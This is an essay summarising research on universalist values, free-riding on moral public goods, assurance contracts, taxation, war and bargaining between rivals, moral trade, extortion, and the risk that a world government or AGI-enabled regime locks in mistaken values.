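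Without a deal, everyone chooses self-sims and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create consensium instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much per galaxy, for a total of 1,000. So a deal makes everyone a thousand times better off by her own standards, even though their values are only slightly universalist.

But an owner who breaks the deal while the others keep it does even better, getting 1 from her own galaxy and 999.999 from the rest. Every owner is tempted to break the deal, and if they all do, each ends up back at 1.

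Forethought's second example has 10 billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what she spends on self-sims, and g is what everybody together spends on consensium. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics adds less than the one before. The paper compares three ways of controlling the money.

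| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler with all the money | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once someone has spent $x on basics, an extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to their utility. This falls to 0.025 at $400, and after that self-sims are a better buy. People acting separately have $10,000 each, so they spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims. A dollar of consensium adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² to the buyer's utility, so nobody buys any. The ruler has the same preferences, so she also spends $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims.

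If everyone acts together, each dollar one person gives up comes with a dollar from everyone else. Her dollar then moves $10 billion into consensium, which is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to her, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. It is also worth more than another dollar of basics once she has spent $100 on them, so everyone puts the remaining $9,900 into consensium.

Each person's total utility rises from 260 to 505, slightly less than double, even though 99% of the money changes use. The result also depends on having enough people. Each person values self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium, so a world of 4 billion people with the same preferences would fund no consensium, however well they coordinated. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

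### Why a contract might fail

People could try to solve the problem with an assurance contract, in which they promise to pay only if enough others promise too. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who helps gets 900 if the others help but loses 100 if they don't, because a low dike is useless. If she stays at home, she gets 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't, so she does better by staying at home in both cases.

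The mayor can promise that work will start only if enough people turn up. Residents then don't risk wasting their effort, but each can still hope that the others will build the dike without her. The mayor could instead promise that work will start only if everybody helps. If the others help, helping is then worth 900 to a resident and refusing is worth 0, because a single refusal means a flood. But this lets one stubborn or confused resident stop the dike from being built, and anyone who expects a refusal has no reason to turn up.

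Tabarrok's solution is a *dominant* assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes a good worth $100 to a person who would have to pay $80 for it. If the contract needs her signature to succeed, signing gets her either the bonus or a net gain of $20, and refusing gets her nothing. The article also reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

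Forethought doubts that the bonus helps much with large groups. A contract that needs everyone's signature still fails if a single person refuses. If it needs only 90%, people are mainly tempted to let the other 90% pay, and the bonus does little to discourage this because nobody receives it when the contract succeeds.

Forethought's model of ordinary assurance contracts shows how strong this temptation can be. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on consensium 1% as much as a dollar spent on self-sims, and each can sign a contract to pay $1 toward consensium if at least 900 sign. If the contract succeeds, everyone gets a benefit worth $9. Yet in one equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time.

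Larger groups can do better or worse, depending on how much they would gain. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% of self-sims, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at only 0.001%, success would still bring each person $900 of benefit for $1, yet Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%. (Solving the paper's own equation gives about 0.1%, which is hardly more encouraging.)

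There are also equilibria in which exactly the required number of people sign, as Tabarrok showed for his own contracts. If exactly 900 sign, each signer knows the deal would fail without her. But all 1,000 people would prefer to be among the 100 who pay nothing, and the contract doesn't determine who those 100 will be.

It is also hard to know how much people value a good. According to *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a dominant assurance contract can raise money in proportion to the number of people if everyone is certain to value the good above some minimum. But if each person's value could be anything from $0 to $1, expected revenue grows only with the square root of the number of people. By the essay's formula, 100 people would pay about $2 in total for a good worth $50 to them, and 10 billion people would pay about $20,000 for a good worth $5 billion. The essay corrects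 Tabarrok's claim that revenue would grow in proportion to the number of people.

### Would better technology solve the problem?

*Liberalism Forever* is more hopeful about bargaining. It predicts that AI will make it easier to process information, check that people keep their promises and make commitments that others can trust. As deals become easier to make, people should be able to bargain their way to efficient outcomes. The paper also argues that the side effects of people's actions are mostly local, so they shouldn't overwhelm markets in a vast civilisation. This is less reassuring for universalists, because they object to torture even when it happens far away.

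Contracts that are easy to make and reliable may still not be enough to fund these goods. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that people first have to decide whether to join the bargaining at all. In their model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient one. They outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency.

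In *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Saijo and Yamato (2008) found a similar problem with schemes that charge each participant according to how much she values an extra unit of the good. In one example, if two people join, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3. If the first stays out, the second still pays 3. The first is then better off, because she saves her whole payment and loses only two fifths of the good. The second would also gain by staying out. As groups get larger, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer and eventually disappear.

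When Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory, people fell short of full efficiency but cooperated more than this theory predicts, especially in larger groups. Theory also leaves some room for large voluntary groups. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, show that as a group grows, its chance of success approaches either 100% or zero, depending on how quickly the fraction of members it needs declines. A lighthouse costs about the same however many people use it, so a bigger town needs a smaller fraction of its residents to pay. But filling galaxies with consensium requires most of the galaxies, however many owners there are.

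Advanced technology could create a new way to free-ride. If the organiser of a contract can read people's values, she can invite exactly those who would gain from signing. But a person who expects this could alter their own mind beforehand to stop caring about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would fund what that person used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organiser could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about the good, but Forethought thinks people would then race to change their values before she made the commitment.

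Forethought hasn't ruled out a voluntary solution, and it spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid. It also describes evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs no enforcer. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason as you do, your decision to fund consensium is evidence that they will fund it too. Deciding to keep your money would be evidence that they will keep theirs, so you can't free-ride on them. This could give even a sole ruler a reason to fund consensium. But it works only for agents who choose acts partly for what those acts indicate about distant strangers, and the paper's three authors disagree about how large the benefit would be.

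### What a tax can do

Governments already solve the free-rider problem by making people pay. Christiano argues in *Moral public goods* that this coercion is essential when a state feeds the hungry, and that libertarians are wrong to think donations could work as well. He would be happy to let purely selfish people opt out, but a government can't identify them by asking, since anyone could claim to be selfish.

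Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under one government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can tax people to fund shared goods they vote for. It warns against giving individuals total control of their own resources, and against having millions of independent states with nobody to make them contribute. It adds that how widely to spread power also depends on other considerations.

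The tax in the 10-billion-person example would take $9,900 out of every $10,000. Everyone in the model gains from it because everyone has the same preferences. But if someone cared nothing for consensium, her utility would fall from 260 to 10. She would have a strong reason to hide her wealth or leave, so a government would need a great deal of power over its subjects to collect the tax.

The number of governments that could fund a shared good depends on how much people care about it. Suppose the 10 billion people live in equal-sized countries, each of which taxes its own citizens. Taxing everyone in a country of n people one dollar raises n dollars for consensium. With the paper's ratio of 5 billion, two countries would only break even and three would fund nothing. With a ratio of 5 million, any country with more than 5 million citizens would fund consensium by itself, so nearly 2,000 governments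 could do it without a world government.

This calculation assumes that consensium stays equally valuable to people however much of it others have already paid for. If it becomes less valuable as others pay for more, countries may free-ride on one another as individuals do. Foreign aid might be an example. Christiano suggests that a rich country whose citizens care equally about themselves, their country and the world might send 10% of its redistribution abroad when acting alone, although everyone would prefer an agreement in which all rich countries sent 50%.

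No authority above the states can tax them for aid. The United Nations has a target of 0.7% of national income, but it can't make any country meet the target. OECD (2026) reports that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to 0.26% of their combined income. This was the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%.

These figures fit the free-rider explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that voters don't care very much about aid. If free-riding were the explanation, small countries should have the least reason to give, because their aid has the least effect on world poverty. Yet the only four countries that exceeded the target, Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden, are all small. People there may give because they think a decent country should, whatever others do.

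### When acting together doesn't help

The results in the 10-billion-person model depend partly on the shape of its utility function. Forethought checked several others, and the table below shows the fraction of all resources that would go to the shared good under each. The first row is the main model. The numbers in the other rows are invented to illustrate the paper's variants.

| Preferences | One ruler | Many people acting separately | Many people acting together |
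|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Both private and shared goods lose value as people get more of them | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Everyone spends a fixed share of her budget on the shared good | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A fixed sum completely satisfies each person's private wants | 99.9% | 33% | 33% |

In the second row, 100 people each have the utility function √x + 0.1√g, where x is private spending and g is spending on the shared good. The shared good gets the least funding when power is spread among people who can't coordinate, more under a ruler, and far more still when people act together. The ruler funds more than people acting separately because she has only her own private wants to satisfy and soon gets little from spending more on them.

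The third row, where coordination has no effect, may be the closest to how people behave now. Forethought notes that people rarely give a much larger percentage of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. Coordination also makes each donated dollar do more good, so this is some evidence that it wouldn't make people give more either. Nobody has yet been rich enough to test the main model, but Forethought thinks it could describe a much richer future, in which people would quickly satisfy the wants that have limits and spend nearly everything else on any want that had none.

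The fourth row has 1,000 people with $1,500 between them. Each wants $1 for herself, has no private use for more, and values a dollar spent on the shared good at a two-thousandth of her private dollar. If everyone gave up that private dollar, the extra $1,000 of the shared good would be worth only half as much to each person as the dollar she gave up. So people keep $1,000 and spend $500 on the shared good. A ruler with all the money keeps $1 and spends $1,499. The extra $999 comes from leaving the other 999 people with nothing for themselves, which few universalists would count as an improvement.

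The shared good might also be worthless or harmful. People could coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as empty nature reserves. Forethought also mentions sadism and nothingness as possible shared goals. A universalist who disagreed with the majority might prefer people to spend their money on themselves. Forethought doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because it thinks most people's values aren't directly opposed. But it concedes that coordination might make a group easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. This is a greater worry for people who care mainly about preventing suffering.

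A popular good can also lose funding to one that fewer people value. Forethought describes a nationalist who values spending on his nation 100 times as much as spending on consensium. He would rather join a billion fellow nationalists in funding the nation than join all 10 billion people in funding consensium, because the larger group is only ten times the size. If everyone felt this way about their own nation, a world government might be able to collect the tax but find little support for spending it on the whole world.

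### A ruler, a tax or independence

In the main model, a universalist who wants only to maximize consensium gets almost none if everyone acts independently, because she controls a ten-billionth of the money and the others buy self-sims. A government that taxes everyone gives her 99% of what she could have. Seizing control of the world herself would add only the last 1%, and she would get nothing if somebody else with ordinary preferences took control. So if she trusts the public to share her idea of the good, she has a strong reason to want a common tax and very little reason to take control herself.

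Her position is much worse if the public wants something she thinks is worthless, because she then gains nothing from the tax. She has the same reason to want control as she would under full independence. If the public wants something she thinks is terrible, she may be safer with no common government.

In the divided world, ending the torture is a moral public good only for the neighbours who mind it. Those neighbours could offer to pay the torturers to stop, but each would prefer the others to pay. A government in their own half could tax them all to fund the payment, without any power over the torturers. Neighbours who don't mind the torture would have to pay too, unless the government could tell who they were.

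## Should rivals with universal values fight for control or share it?

If the torturers object to untortured animals as strongly as the neighbours object to torture, each side has the same kind of reason to take over the other's half of the world. Whether either should try depends on its chance of winning, how much a fight would destroy and what deal the other side would accept instead.

### How good do the odds have to be?

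In the earlier model, the world is worth s + (1 − s)e to a holder with a share s of its resources, where e is the value of a unit in other hands. Suppose the holder can bid for control, winning everything with probability p and otherwise losing everything. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth e, so the bid is worth p + (1 − p)e on average. This exceeds the value of sharing by (p − s)(1 − e).

For any e below 1, this is positive only if p is greater than s. So if fighting uses up and destroys nothing, a holder that doesn't mind risk should bid only when its chance of winning exceeds its present share, however bad its rival's values are. With 30% of the world and a 25% chance of winning, it should not bid even against the torturers. A worse rival makes victory more valuable and defeat worse in the same proportion, which changes the size of the expected gain or loss but not its sign. If the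 holder has a 30% share and a 40% chance of winning, a bid gains it 0.01 on average when e is 0.9, and 0.3 when e is −2.

Real fights destroy things. Suppose this one destroys a fraction c of all resources, whoever wins, and that what it destroys is then worth nothing. The bid is now worth (1 − c)(p + (1 − p)e), which is better than sharing if

p > (s + ce/(1 − e)) / (1 − c).

The table applies this to a holder with 40% of the world and a fight that destroys a fifth of it.

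| Value of a unit in the rival's hands (e) | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 37.5% |
| −2 | 33% |

The destruction caused by fighting discourages a holder who likes most of what its rival does, but encourages one who thinks the rival does serious harm, because destroying resources also prevents the harm people would have done with them. When e is −1, the holder should fight even if its chance of winning is slightly below its share. The same is true whenever a holder judges the world as a whole to be worse than nothing. For a holder with a 40% share, that means an e below about −0.67.

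This alarming result depends on giving a ruined city a value of zero. Wars also kill and injure people, and a universalist has to count the victims on both sides. If their suffering were worth −0.1 in total, the chance needed at an e of −1 would rise from 37.5% to about 44%.

Attitudes to risk can matter even more. Someone who doesn't care what others do, and whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her share, values 40% of the world about 63% as much as all of it. She would need about a 63% chance of winning to give up a secure 40% and fight, even if the fight destroyed nothing. But someone who demands that a wrong occur nowhere would fight for any chance of total victory, however small, because she gets nothing from a share that leaves the wrong in place elsewhere.

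### Why do rivals fight when both could do better?

If two rivals control the whole world between them, their shares add up to 1, and so do their chances of winning a fight. This means they can't both have a chance of winning that is greater than their share. If one rival would gain on average from a fight that destroyed nothing, the other would lose on average, so the second rival has a reason to offer the first a larger share instead.

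Suppose one side holds 40% of the world's resources but has a 60% chance of winning a fight, the fight would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side sees the other's use of resources as worthless but harmless. Fighting is then worth an expected 48% of the original resources to the stronger side and 32% to the weaker one. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gave the stronger side between 48% and 68%.

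Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, as long as both sides lose something by fighting. So even if each side expected to gain from a war, we still have to explain why they didn't find a deal that would have spared them those losses.

Rivals may fight because they misjudge their odds of winning. In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both sides are certain they will win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no division of $100 can give them both that much.

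Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about this, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it. Fearon thinks secrets explain only some misjudgements, and that leaders may also reason badly or believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. People who think God or history is on their side may be especially likely to overrate their chances.

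However, better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more confident that it couldn't satisfy Hitler.

Rivals may also fight because they want something they can't divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. World supremacy is also indivisible, since a singleton has only one agency at the top. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can compensate the loser or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. Powell thinks the real difficulty is trust, since a coin toss would settle a dispute over a throne with less harm than a war, but only if the loser accepted the result.

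### Promises that a rising power can't keep

Trust is hardest to maintain when power is shifting. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance next year, and the war would again destroy a fifth of everything. For the declining side, fighting now is worth 48% of the world. Fighting next year will be worth only 16%, so the rising side could then take the rest without provoking a war. Both sides would prefer a permanent equal split to fighting now, but the rising side can't guarantee that it will respect the split once it is stronger, so the declining side may attack now.

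Fearon emphasises that a declining side can have reason to fight because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. He thinks German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they feared Russia's growing strength, though he doubts that this alone caused the war. Russell's argument for acting before the Soviet Union had the bomb also relied on an expected shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to rivalry over AI and argues that unreliable promises, in particular, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

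Concessions can shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns couldn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that, according to Fearon, both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

Powell adds that peace can consume more resources than war if each side has to stay armed forever. Suppose two equal rivals each spend a quarter of their resources on deterring the other. Sharing is then worth 0.375 of the total to each, if neither cares what the other does with its share. A single war that destroyed a fifth of everything and ended the need for weapons would be worth 0.4 to each, since each has an even chance of winning what is left.

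A common authority that could guarantee borders would remove much of this pressure to fight without letting either side rule the other. Even people with parochial values would have a reason to want such an authority. But the authority would have to be strong enough to restrain the rising side, which would give each rival a reason to try to control it.

### When the side that cares more gives in

Universalist values can also lead their holders to surrender. Wei Dai devised a game that shows how. At most one of its two players can win, and they value the outcomes as follows.

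| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and has a button. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which lets B win, or pass the button to B. If A passes, B has the same options, except that pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

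If B gets the button, B will press it, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so A values passing at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing at 1.8, and surrendering at 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins everything without anyone pressing the button.

B has the advantage because it considers A winning no better than both of them losing. A can't adopt the same attitude without changing what it cares about. Surrendering is still the right choice by A's own standards, because every other choice would leave A worse off on average.

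The result depends on how much A values B's victory. With the other numbers unchanged, A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A, which is 60% of the value A places on its own victory. If A thought B's victory was worthless, or worse than both of them losing, A would press the button. So caring about what happens after a defeat can make someone surrender to a tolerable rival but fight a terrible one.

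The order of moves matters too. If B moved first, B would press the button immediately, because A would prefer to pass on its turn, leaving B with only a 50% chance. A's caution would then not prevent a 40% risk of disaster.

In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second, unclaimed one. Each uses up some of its own resources in the competition and gets a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total resources used. If each cares only about its own resources, each uses up half of what it has. They end up with three quarters of a galaxy each, but could have had a whole galaxy each if they had agreed to split the new one equally.

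If each player also values each unit of the other's resources at e, each spends (1 − e)/4 of a galaxy. That is 5% of what each player owns when e is 0.9, and all of it when e is −1. So universalists who mostly approve of each other waste much less on competition than parochial players do, while universalists who consider each other harmful waste more.

### Trading conduct instead of land

Fearon's argument depends on fighting being a loss for both sides. That may not hold for two groups of universalists who hate what the other does. If the neighbours and the torturers each hold half of the world and value the other's half at −2 a unit, this division is worth −0.5 to each. An even fight that destroyed a fifth of everything would be worth −0.4 to each, ignoring the suffering it caused. Both would therefore prefer to fight, and no other division of the land would satisfy them both. In this model,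 the same is true whenever both values of e are negative and their product is greater than 1.

But they could still make a deal about how each side uses its land. If both groups agreed to keep no animals, the neighbours would see no torture and the torturers would see no untortured animals. Even if each group then thought its own half was worthless, both would value the result at 0, which is better than −0.4.

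*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria wants to reduce animal suffering, while Paul cares about global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria donates 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and each thinks the world is better for it.

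People can trade even when they oppose each other. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Both can prefer this deal even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then thinks the two political donations together are worth $500 to their own cause, so both prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

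For the 2012 American presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donors in this way and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

Moral trades also require a lot of trust. Victoria has to know whether Paul is avoiding meat, and Ord thinks inspections or a deposit could help with that. It is harder for her to know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this "counterfactual trust" and says contract law seems powerless to provide it.

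### When trade turns into extortion

Counterfactual trust would be a serious problem in the divided world. If the neighbours offered to pay the torturers for every farm they closed, the torturers might open new farms in order to close them. Forethought points out that both parties to an ordinary moral trade can agree that making the trade possible did no harm, whereas the victim of a threat may think the world is worse because someone made the threat, whether or not she gives in. Paying people to stop something they already wanted to do is a trade, but it becomes extortion if they started doing it to get paid, and the neighbours might not be able to tell which was happening.

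Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is hopeful about trade where extortion isn't a problem. For example, most people in the future might not care about the welfare of digital minds, but if treating them well were cheap, a minority who did care could pay for it without having to outvote or conquer the indifferent majority. Like *Liberalism Forever*, the essay expects advanced AI to make contracts more reliable.

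Trade helps much less when rivals both want as many resources as possible for uses that have little in common. A religious believer may gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with a follower of a rival god, because the environmentalist wants different things. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences, such people would make up about one in 100 of those who want ever more resources, and the other 99 would want the same galaxies for other uses.

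The timing of a bargain could make a large difference, because people who could get most of what they want from modest wealth today may want ever more once they are rich. An early agreement might therefore satisfy them with fewer resources. But the outcome also depends on each side's power when they bargain and on what would happen if they failed to agree.

If nobody could make threats that destroy value, Forethought thinks trade could lead to a future that achieves most of its possible value, except on views that always favor having more resources. If people spent even a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats, the future would probably fall short of this on most of the views Forethought considers. The main exceptions are views that cap the value of good things, let good and bad outcomes offset each other, and don't give much more weight to the bad ones. Forethought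 concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up other benefits. This supports a narrow global rule against extortion much more than it supports a fight for control.

### Should one person seek as much power as possible?

Forethought doubts that most rivals would end up agreeing, even if they thought about ethics for a long time. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

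Someone who expects no agreement may conclude that she should gather as much power as she can. In reply, Forethought supposes that she has a billionth of all power and that the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she had complete control. Multiplying her power by 100 over a lifetime would raise the future's value to only a millionth of that amount.

Suppose instead that a large fraction of people would come to share the right values under good conditions. The future would be worth far more by her standards, and she could do more good by protecting it. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best possible value, raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would do about as much good as her career of seeking power would in the other case. Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do more than that.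 So she should mostly act as if broad agreement were possible, unless she thinks it very unlikely.

This argument works well for an ordinary person but is much weaker for anyone who might actually win. Someone with 10% of the world and a 50% chance of taking the rest without destroying anything would gain 0.4 on average, even if she saw her rivals as useless rather than harmful. Forethought acknowledges that its conclusion may not hold for people who can enormously multiply their power, and those are the people whose restraint matters most to everyone else.

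### Restraint towards people with other values

Much of Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is about AI systems with values unlike ours, but he points out that the fear of such systems could extend to other people. If even small differences in values would make someone else's ideal future nearly worthless to you, you have a reason to want control over other people too.

Carlsmith resists this way of thinking. An agent that kills everyone to make paperclips has a strange goal, but it also shows no respect for anyone else's life or boundaries. Someone who seized the world for a better purpose might show the same disrespect. He argues that tolerance and respect for boundaries also help people with different values live together without constant fighting. These norms allow people to defend themselves against an aggressor, but they don't treat having different values as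 aggression.

These norms are easier to apply to the utilitarian's empty valley than to the torturers' farms, where respecting the border means letting the torturers violate the bodies of the animals inside. Someone who thinks animals have boundaries of their own has to choose between respecting the torturers' border and protecting the animals' boundaries.

Restraint can also reduce the fear that leads to war. In the earlier example of shifting power, the declining side preferred a fight worth 0.48 because its rival might soon leave it with only 16% of the world. If the declining side were sure that the rising side would respect an equal split, waiting would be worth 0.5 and it would have no reason to attack. But the rising side would have to show its restraint before it became powerful, when a ruthless rival would also have reason to act tolerantly.

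## How much does the risk of locking in mistaken values count against a singleton?

Whether one side wins control of the whole world or both sides agree to a common government, the values in charge could turn out to be mistaken. States can go bad too, but Bostrom points out that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

A bad state also has neighbours, and Bostrom lists several ways they limit the damage. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, more successful states may overtake it, and may intervene or invade. Some of its people may emigrate, and inventions made elsewhere may reach those who stay. A more flourishing country can also inspire reform or revolution by its example. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because there would be no other country.

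Rival countries can even change the minds of a regime's future leaders. The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the succession problem. While freer countries exist, such a regime has to let potential successors learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may demoralise them. A world government would remove this dilemma, and Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger.

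A singleton could still change from within, as Britain did when it freed the slaves in its colonies. But internal correction may work less well on a world scale. According to the Cato Institute essay, a world government would worsen voter ignorance, which is already a problem in national democracies. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as a safeguard. That could help it stay good, but the rulers of a bad singleton would have little reason to do the same.

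### How could values last for millions of years?

History gives little reason to expect any regime to last. But Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that the usual causes of change could disappear after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

| Cause of change | Past example | How it might disappear |
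|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | One government controls the world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine may stop humans ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Nothing important is left to invent |
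| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or allow one to succeed | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers |

To make values last, a regime would first have to preserve them accurately. A written constitution can't settle every future dispute, but founders could store an artificial mind that had learned in great detail what they meant. To protect it from hardware faults, computers could repeat each step several times and use the most common answer, which makes the error rate fall exponentially as the number of repetitions grows. Storing copies in many places would protect it from any local disaster.

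The regime would also have to keep acting on those values. An AI system must learn new facts to be useful, which might gradually alter its goals. A cautious regime could restart the original mind for each difficult decision, brief many copies of it in different ways and let them discuss the answer. If some argument reliably made the copies disagree, the regime could prevent any of them from hearing it again. It could even halt all progress in philosophy or technology.

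Finally, the regime would have to defeat its opponents. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone. It might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming a comparable rival, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by letting everything stagnate. But they mostly argue about what is possible, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals even its founders could never change.

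Their argument also assumes that people can learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals. If careful philosophical inquiry leads everyone to the same values, only regimes that refused to inquire could preserve different ones. Before their paper, the case for lock-in was less developed. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

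### From ten years to forever

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

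Whether such a regime could last forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in each of these lengthening periods, the regime would certainly fall eventually, but it would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years. A regime with a constant 1% risk every year would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

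Longer lives alone might not keep rulers in power much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated. Being able to choose the values of one's successors may matter more. If moral progress depends partly on new generations seeing things differently from their parents, it could slow or stop once parents can design their children's values and companies can design those of AI systems.

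MacAskill's idea of lock-in therefore includes cases in which change is still possible. The people in power might be free to change the world's values but never want to.

### How likely is lock-in?

MacAskill doesn't give a single probability of lock-in. Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. So he thinks this century will settle much, but far from all, of how good the future will be. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with a 50% chance of each. Its variance would fall by a third if this century's events moved the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%.

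His view depends partly on how soon advanced AI arrives. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast AI progress) begins within ten years.

Other estimates are about totalitarianism. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that even if a world government were established, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50%.

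All these numbers are personal judgements, and none is the probability that a singleton would lock in mistaken values. Even a tolerant, democratic world state could permanently lock in a mistake that nearly all its citizens shared.

A more general argument is that some kind of lock-in will happen eventually. If a civilisation has a one in a thousand chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years, and is almost certain to do so within ten thousand. But the annual chance needn't stay the same, and people may be able to reduce it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting institutions that could prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity.

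### Is it safer to have ten regions than one?

Distributing power spreads the risk of bad values, much as buying shares in ten companies instead of one spreads the risk of a loss. This seems safer, but it doesn't by itself improve the average result. If a singleton has a 30% chance of having good values, the expected share of the world under good values is 30%. If ten equal regions each have an independent 30% chance, the expected share is also 30%.

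Whether someone should prefer the ten regions therefore depends on what she wants.

| What she wants | One singleton | Ten independent regions |
|---|---|---|
| As large a good share as possible | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A good share, with each addition mattering less (square root of the share) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| At least one good region | 30% chance | 97% chance |
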